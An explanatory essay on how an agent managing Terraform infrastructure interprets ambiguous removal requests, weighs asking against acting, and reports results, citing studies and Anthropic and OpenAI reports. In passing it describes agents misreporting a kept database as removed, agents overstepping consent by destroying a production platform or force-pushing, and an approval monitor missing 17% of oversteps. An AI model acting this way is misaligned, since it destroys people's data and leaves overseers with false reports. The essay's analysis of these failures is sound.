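A workable rule is to treat a request as covering the steps it requires, as long as those steps don't destroy anything the user hasn't named. That includes editing the references but not erasing the data, because the agent can take the database out of Terraform without erasing anything.

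Protection settings are a hard case for this boundary. Suppose the user asks the agent to destroy the database and its block contains `prevent_destroy = true`. The agent has to remove that line to carry out the request, but somebody wrote it to prevent this action. Clubic describes a similar case from the Model Spec. A user has asked GPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant. GPT asks one question and places the order if the user confirms the exception. If the same user orders cupcakes for their child's class, GPT asks nothing, because the earlier instruction didn't cover that kind of order.

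An agent can handle `prevent_destroy` in the same way. If the user set it and now wants the database deleted, the agent need only ask once before removing the line and continuing. If a colleague set it, the user may not know why, so the agent should find out who set it. If the line came with a template and protects a preview environment, the agent hardly needs to ask, provided the user has already authorised it to remove protection from those environments.

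Strong wording doesn't widen the permission much either. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells GPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service explains that only bereaved travellers are exempt. GPT may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. Likewise, a user who writes "get the staging bill down, whatever it takes" cares a lot about the bill but hasn't authorised the agent to erase another team's data.

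An agent must keep to explicit limits even when crossing them would help the user. According to Clubic, if GPT is booking a business trip to London with a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, it must stay within both. If a user tells the agent to reduce costs but not to delete anything, and the agent finds an expensive database that nobody seems to need, it should report the database and leave it alone.

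### Where the least destructive reading fails

Sometimes the user plainly asks for destruction. A colleague told "Delete the staging database and its data, the project is over" would not seriously consider a milder reading, so the agent should delete the database. It can still choose the less destructive option for any details the user left open. Unless the user has to erase every copy, taking a final snapshot before deletion still meets the request and allows the data to be restored if the deletion was a mistake. The agent has to mention the snapshot, because storing it costs money and the user may believe that no copy exists.

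Even when the verb is clear, the object can still be unclear. If three preview environments are running, "destroy the preview environment" doesn't specify which one, so the agent should look for the pull request that the user is working on. The user authorised the agent to destroy only that environment and nothing else in the same configuration, so the agent has to find a command whose plan lists only that environment.

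An agent should rank the readings by what the user would need to do to correct a mistake, including noticing it. Stopping Terraform's management of the database deletes less than any other way of taking it out of Terraform, but if the user wanted the database destroyed, this leaves a costly orphan, which is worse than no change at all. An agent that ranked the readings only by how much they delete would miss this harm.

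Leaving the pull request unmerged avoids most of this problem, because the database stays in the configuration until a person decides to merge. Before merging, the reviewers should know who will manage the database afterward. If the other team has agreed to take it over, the database will be orphaned only until that team imports it. The agent should recommend against merging if nobody has agreed to manage it.

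Whether an action is mild depends partly on what the user meant, so an agent can't use one ranking of actions for every request. For example, an agent might switch the database off as a compromise, which cuts the cost and keeps the data. That is mild if the user wants the database gone, but if the user is handing it over, it causes the outage they were trying to avoid.

The agent also can't use mildness to choose between two incompatible readings that are equally mild. Suppose the user types "move the staging database out of this project". The user could mean to move it to a new configuration that their own team maintains, or to the other team's. Either move would leave the database running with its data intact and be easy to reverse, but the agent can't do both because only one configuration should manage the database.

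Here the agent has to go by the user's most likely intention or ask. If the new configuration already contains a copy of the database's block, the user's team is probably keeping the database, and the agent can act on that assumption and say so, because a mistake would do little harm. Without such a clue, it can still prepare the `removed` block in the old project, which is needed under either reading. It should leave that change unmerged until the user names a destination, because otherwise no configuration would manage the database in the meantime.

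### A default is not a refusal

A default reading applies only while the user's meaning is unclear. Once the user writes "I mean delete it, data included", an agent that keeps to the milder reading is refusing the request. It may have good grounds to refuse, for instance if the user has no authority over the database, but it then has to say that it is refusing and why, so that the user can ask someone who does.

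The worst outcome, worse than an open refusal, is that the agent keeps something the user wanted destroyed and lets them believe it is gone. Suppose the user asks the agent to destroy a database. Out of caution, the agent only takes it out of Terraform, which leaves it running, and replies "Done, I've removed the staging database." If the user had promised a customer that the data would be erased, the company has broken that promise without knowing it.

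The same reply would be almost as bad after a genuine attempt to follow an unclear request, because "removed" is true under all three readings. The user would interpret the reply the way they meant the request and see no sign of a misunderstanding. An agent that acts on a default should therefore describe the results in words that fit only one reading.

For the staging database, the report might read: "I took 'remove' to mean that Terraform should stop managing the database. I've opened a pull request that does this but haven't merged it. The database will keep running and you'll keep paying for it. If you want it deleted, you can change `destroy = false` to `destroy = true` before anyone merges. Merging would then erase the 200 GB of test data. Another team's account has logged in to this database, so I suggest checking with them first. I couldn't find out whether a backup exists."

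Each sentence lets the user catch a different mistake. The first gives the agent's reading of the request, and the next two show what has and hasn't changed. The cost alerts a user who wanted the database gone. The instruction for switching includes the deadline because the edit works only before the merge. The warning about the other team tells the user something they may not have known when they wrote the request, and the last sentence keeps them from assuming that the agent checked the backups.

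After destroying a preview environment, the agent can be much briefer. It should name the environment, state how many resources it destroyed, and list anything it left behind, such as a snapshot or the code that would rebuild the environment at the next apply. A user who expected it to destroy three resources and reads that it destroyed 14 has a reason to investigate immediately, while any backups still exist.

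## When should the assistant ask, and what should it say?

An agent can ask instead of relying on a default reading if somebody is available to answer and the answer is worth the interruption. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) describes this trade-off in LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut drafted the appointment if the probability was high, asked the user if it was in between, and did nothing if it was low.

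Horvitz found the two thresholds by comparing the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. The upper threshold for the staging database, calculated earlier from invented figures, is 0.99875. The agent should destroy the database without asking only if *p*, the probability that the user wants it destroyed, is above this. The lower threshold is the loss from asking divided by the loss from wrongly keeping the database, *c*/*K* = 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The agent should therefore ask if *p* is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.99875. For the preview environment, it should ask only if *p* is between 0.1 and 0.75.

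LookOut also let users set both thresholds. A team could do the same for its agent, for instance by telling it to always ask before destroying anything that holds data.

People seem to follow a rougher version of this rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people short scenarios, such as a friend asking for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. In the high-stakes scenarios, a mistake meant something like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask a clarifying question. The rating rose by about 20 points when the request became uncertain, but no further when there were more options. Making the mistake more serious added only four or five points. People may be more careful in real situations, but an agent that copied these ratings would give too little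 weight to the damage it could do.

### Four steps before asking

Before it asks anything, the agent should work through these steps in order:

1. Look up everything relevant that it can read without changing anything.
2. Draft a change for each reading that remains, and produce a plan for each draft.
3. Compare the plans to see whether the readings lead to different results.
4. Ask if they do and the difference matters. Otherwise, go ahead and report which reading it followed.

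Suppose the user has typed "remove the staging database from Terraform", and neither the conversation nor the ticket gives a reason. The agent starts with commands that only read:

```
git grep -n "staging"
terraform state list
aws rds describe-db-instances --db-instance-identifier staging-db
aws rds describe-db-snapshots --db-instance-identifier staging-db --snapshot-type manual
```

The first command finds the database's block and the pipeline script, but no second copy of the block. The second confirms that Terraform manages only one staging database. The third shows that the database is running and has automated backups, and the fourth finds no manual snapshots. The agent also reads the login records, which show that an account from another team last connected 20 days ago.

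If the assistant reads the files first, it doesn't have to ask the user for information that is already in them. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from 500 descriptions of real software problems and let agents question a simulated user who had the full text. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked an average of 4.03 questions, while Qwen 3 Coder started asking immediately and averaged 6.02. Both models got about the same amount of new information from the answers.

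The agent may still not know what the user wants after reading the files. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a study of agents that build software for clients, instructs its questioning agent to treat the behavior of existing code as "evidence, not proof" of what the client wants next. Earlier removals in the repository are also only evidence of what the user wants.

The agent then writes two drafts on separate branches. Both replace the database's `resource` block with a `removed` block, one with `destroy = false` and the other with `destroy = true`. It runs `terraform plan` on each and compares the summary lines:

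```
keep-running   0 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy
delete         0 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy
```

Moving the code to another project wouldn't need a third draft, because it starts with the same change as the first.

Only one of the two plans would destroy the database, which holds 200 GB of data and has no manual snapshot, so the agent should ask. If somebody had already deleted the database by hand, neither plan would destroy anything, and the agent could clean up the code without asking.

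### Why compare plans?

A plan that runs without errors doesn't show that the agent has understood the request. In *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis*, about 90% of the configurations passed Terraform's checks at the first attempt, whichever method of asking questions the researchers used. The methods differed in how closely the configurations matched what the user wanted.

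The paper's own method finds questions by comparing drafts. A model writes about ten possible configurations for the request, and a program lists where they differ. The model turns one difference into a yes-or-no question, discards the drafts that conflict with the answer, and repeats. On 300 Terraform tasks, with five questions each and Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, the results scored 64.7 out of 100 for structural similarity to the intended configuration, compared with 53.2 when the same model simply made up its own questions. A language model played the user in both cases.

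The method would need a change before an agent could use it for removals. It prefers disagreements that split the drafts evenly, which it measures by entropy. If a share *q* of the drafts is on one side, the entropy is

*H* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

An even split gives *H* = 1. If nine of ten drafts destroy the staging database and one keeps it, *H* is 0.47, so the method would rank that question below any even split, such as one over the size of a server. It discards questions on which nearly all drafts agree. For a removal, the agent should rank questions by the loss that a wrong guess could cause, and it should ask even if only one draft in ten keeps the data.

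### How long can the question wait?

Reading and planning take time, and an answer about the user's goal is less useful if it comes late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 tasks with some information missing, then supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. They ran more than 6,000 trials. The table shows the results for missing goals on the benchmark where timing mattered most.

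| When the agent learned the goal | Chance of at least one success in three attempts |
|---|---|
| From the start | 80% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% |
| After 30% | 50% |
| After 50% | 44% |
| After 70% | 39% |
| Never | 40% |

According to the paper's abstract, goal information loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work. That is slightly overstated, because about a quarter of the gain remained at 30%. These figures also come from small groups.

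Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by how much of the work already depends on the missing information. If *C*(*t*) is that share at time *t*, the value of an answer is at most

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

An agent that has only read files and drafted plans hasn't committed the user to anything, so *C* is close to zero and asking is still useful. Once the pipeline has destroyed the database, an answer can't bring back the data. The agent can therefore read first, but it has to ask before changing anything it can't easily restore.

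In 300 further sessions where models could ask at any point, they tended to ask late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### A poor question and a good one

This is a poor question:

> Are you sure you want to remove the staging database?

A confirmation question that repeats the ambiguous word from the request doesn't help the agent work out what the user meant, because a user who is handing the database over and a user who wants it deleted would both answer yes. It also gives the user no information that might change their mind.

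After the four steps, the agent can write a better one:

> You asked me to remove the staging database (`staging-db`) from Terraform. Should the database keep running? If so, Terraform will stop managing it, but the data will stay and you'll keep paying for the database. If not, I'll prepare a change that deletes the database and its automated backups. I found no other snapshot, so the 200 GB of test data would probably be lost for good. An account from another team last logged in 20 days ago, so that team may still need the database. I suggest keeping it running for now. I've drafted a pull request that only removes it from Terraform, and I won't merge it before you answer.

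The message names the resource, so a user who meant a different database can object. It describes what would happen to the database and its data under each reading of the request, which a user can judge without knowing what a `removed` block is. It also proposes a default, so a busy user can answer in one word.

Whether the user can answer a question matters as much as what it is about. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) compared questions that users could and couldn't answer about software problems. The answerable ones tended to ask for something specific that the user could see or do, such as sharing an error message. The researchers trained a small model to ask such questions, focusing on the information that most affected success, and tested it with a simulated user on 250 incomplete problem descriptions.

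| Who asked the questions | Questions per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| The trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full description | 0 | 41.6% |

Leaving answerability out of the training lowered the success rate to 24.4%, hardly better than not asking. Many users of the staging database couldn't answer a question like "Should I set `skip_final_snapshot` to true?" The agent can get the same decision by asking "Do you want to keep a copy of the data?", and it only needs to ask this if the user has chosen deletion.

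The wording also determines what happens when a user says yes without reading the question. A careless yes to "Shall I delete the database?" destroys the data, while a careless yes to "Should the database keep running?" keeps it. In the earlier example, one in ten of the users who wanted to keep the database approved its deletion, and the average loss from asking was 0.45 hours. If the agent asks the second question instead, and one in ten of the users who want the database destroyed carelessly say yes, the average loss is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095 hours, about a fifth as much.

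### What asking too much costs

A needless question takes a few minutes of the user's time and, more seriously, leads people to stop reading the questions, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's automatic mode, it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, the messages that ask whether the agent may run a command or change a file. By August, the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

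A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the results to justify making automatic mode the default. Even so, the decline is what one would expect if people tire of prompts.

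Users who get too many prompts also switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either run Claude Code with permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. They may then not see a prompt before a harmful deletion.

To ask less, an agent has to recognise needless questions. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI counts a request for confirmation as unnecessary if the agent could already act on the task and no policy or ambiguity requires it to wait. By that definition, asking "Are you sure?" after "destroy the preview environment" is needless if there is only one such environment, while the question about the staging database isn't. OpenAI built a test environment around this behaviour, but used it to measure whether a second model could detect needless questions from the agent's reasoning. The card doesn't report how often GPT-5.6 asks them.

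A fair score has to penalise both kinds of mistake. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) does so with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, and recall is the share of the missing facts that it asks about. The score combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task lacks one fact and the agent asks ten questions, only one of them relevant, precision is 0.1, recall is 1 and the score is 0.18. An agent that never asks finds none of the missing facts, so it gets no credit. The formula weights every missing fact equally, though, so failing to ask about a file name lowers the score as much as failing to ask about 200 GB of data.

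Telling agents to ask more often has mixed results. *Ambig-SWE* gave models either complete or incomplete task descriptions and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. With the strongest encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing for 18% of the incomplete descriptions, down from 44% with a neutral instruction, and it rarely asked needlessly. Llama 3.1 70B asked nothing for only 6% of the incomplete descriptions, but it also asked questions for 93% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instruction. These are older models, and the agents in UnderSpecBench also varied widely in how often they asked.

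### Why a permission prompt can't replace the question

A permission prompt lets the user approve or reject a particular command. By the time it appears, the agent has already decided what the request means, and the user may not be able to tell from the command what the agent decided.

Suppose the user wants the staging database deleted, but the agent thinks they only want Terraform to stop managing it. The approval prompt shows `terraform state rm aws_db_instance.staging`. On many systems `rm` deletes files, so the user assumes this command deletes the database and approves it. The database keeps running, and the user finds out from the next bill. A user who wants to keep the database but stop managing it with Terraform might misread the command the same way and reject it.

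The opposite mistake can also get past a permission prompt. To publish the draft with `destroy = true`, an agent needs permission to run `git push`, which developers approve many times a day. The pipeline later destroys the infrastructure without another prompt from the agent.

People object more often when they see the whole proposal. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject one just to improve it, so the difference doesn't measure attention alone. But it suggests that people are more likely to catch a misunderstanding in a description of the intended result than in a command.

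Having a second model approve actions doesn't settle what the user meant either. In an early test on 52 real oversteps collected by Anthropic, the second model let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite colleagues' work.

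Even after the user clarifies what they want deleted, the assistant needs to check what the command will delete. Grigorev and his agent agreed to delete only the duplicates, but the agent then ran a command that destroyed the production platform. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### When nobody can answer

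Agents increasingly run overnight or inside a pipeline, where a question would go unanswered for hours. An agent in that situation has three options for the staging database.

| Option | What the team finds in the morning | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | An unchanged database and a message explaining why the agent stopped | Somebody still has to do all the work |
| Prepare a change for review | An unchanged database and an unmerged pull request | A colleague could merge it without reading it |
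| Take a recoverable first step, such as switching the database off | A stopped database with its data intact | The other team's tests fail if they run that night |

Stopping is the safest option if the agent can't tell which resource the user means, because any draft would be a guess. Claude Code's automatic mode similarly hands control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. In an unattended run, it ends the process instead because nobody is there to ask.

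For the staging database, preparing a change is better because the agent knows which database the user means and can finish most of the work without affecting it. Horvitz recommended something similar for uncertain cases, "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

The pull request has to contain the question, since the person who reads it in the morning may not have seen the conversation. Its description should start with "Should this database keep running?" and include both plans. The agent should also make sure that the repository doesn't merge pull requests automatically once their tests pass, because the draft could then be merged before anyone has made a decision. The agent can then continue with any tasks that don't depend on the answer.

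A reversible first step makes sense when waiting does harm. If customers' records are exposed, for example, blocking outside access for the night may be justified even if it makes a test fail. Saving a few hours of running costs doesn't justify risking the other team's tests. The agent needs authority even for a reversible step, so a team that wants the agent to take one should give permission beforehand.

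If the agent has asked and nobody has replied, it still doesn't have permission. A message such as "I'll delete the database at 6 am unless you object" would let the agent destroy data because the person who would have objected was asleep. This kind of message is harmless when the action is recoverable, such as opening a pull request.

### Whose answer counts?

The user knows what they meant by the request, but if they answer "delete it", that doesn't mean the other team agrees to lose its test data too.

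Anthropic's default rules for automatic mode block changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create. Under these rules, only the repository the user is working in is trusted until somebody adds more. Anthropic also lists a typical honest mistake, in which an agent believes that a resource is only for testing when other people share it. An agent could easily make this mistake with a database called "staging."

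The agent should ask the user first, because the answer may make a second question unnecessary. If the database is going to keep running and the user's team will go on paying for it, the other team loses nothing. If the user wants it deleted, the agent can draft a message for the other team:

> We're planning to delete the staging database (`staging-db`). An account from your team last logged in 20 days ago. Do you still need the database or any of its 200 GB of test data? We won't delete anything until you answer.

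The user can send this, or the agent can add the other team as a reviewer on the pull request. If the user replies "They're fine with it", the agent should ask for the other team's answer in writing, for example in the ticket. The user may be remembering a conversation about a different database, and the deletion would be permanent.

How much say a team has in deleting a database should depend on what it stands to lose. A team that only reads from the database should get enough notice to find a replacement, but not a veto, because a veto for everybody who has ever connected could block every deletion. A team that loaded its own data has a stronger claim, and the agent should wait until that team consents or has a copy of the data. If the two teams disagree, the agent should leave the database running and refer the decision to somebody with authority over both.

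An answer from another agent doesn't count as the user's. In larger systems, one agent often delegates part of a task to a second, which receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be. Anthropic points out that every task then looks fully authorised to the second agent. Claude Code therefore checks the instructions when the first agent hands them over, while it can still compare them with what the user wrote. If the second agent asks whether to delete the staging database and the first says yes, that answer is only a guess unless it came from a person entitled to give it.
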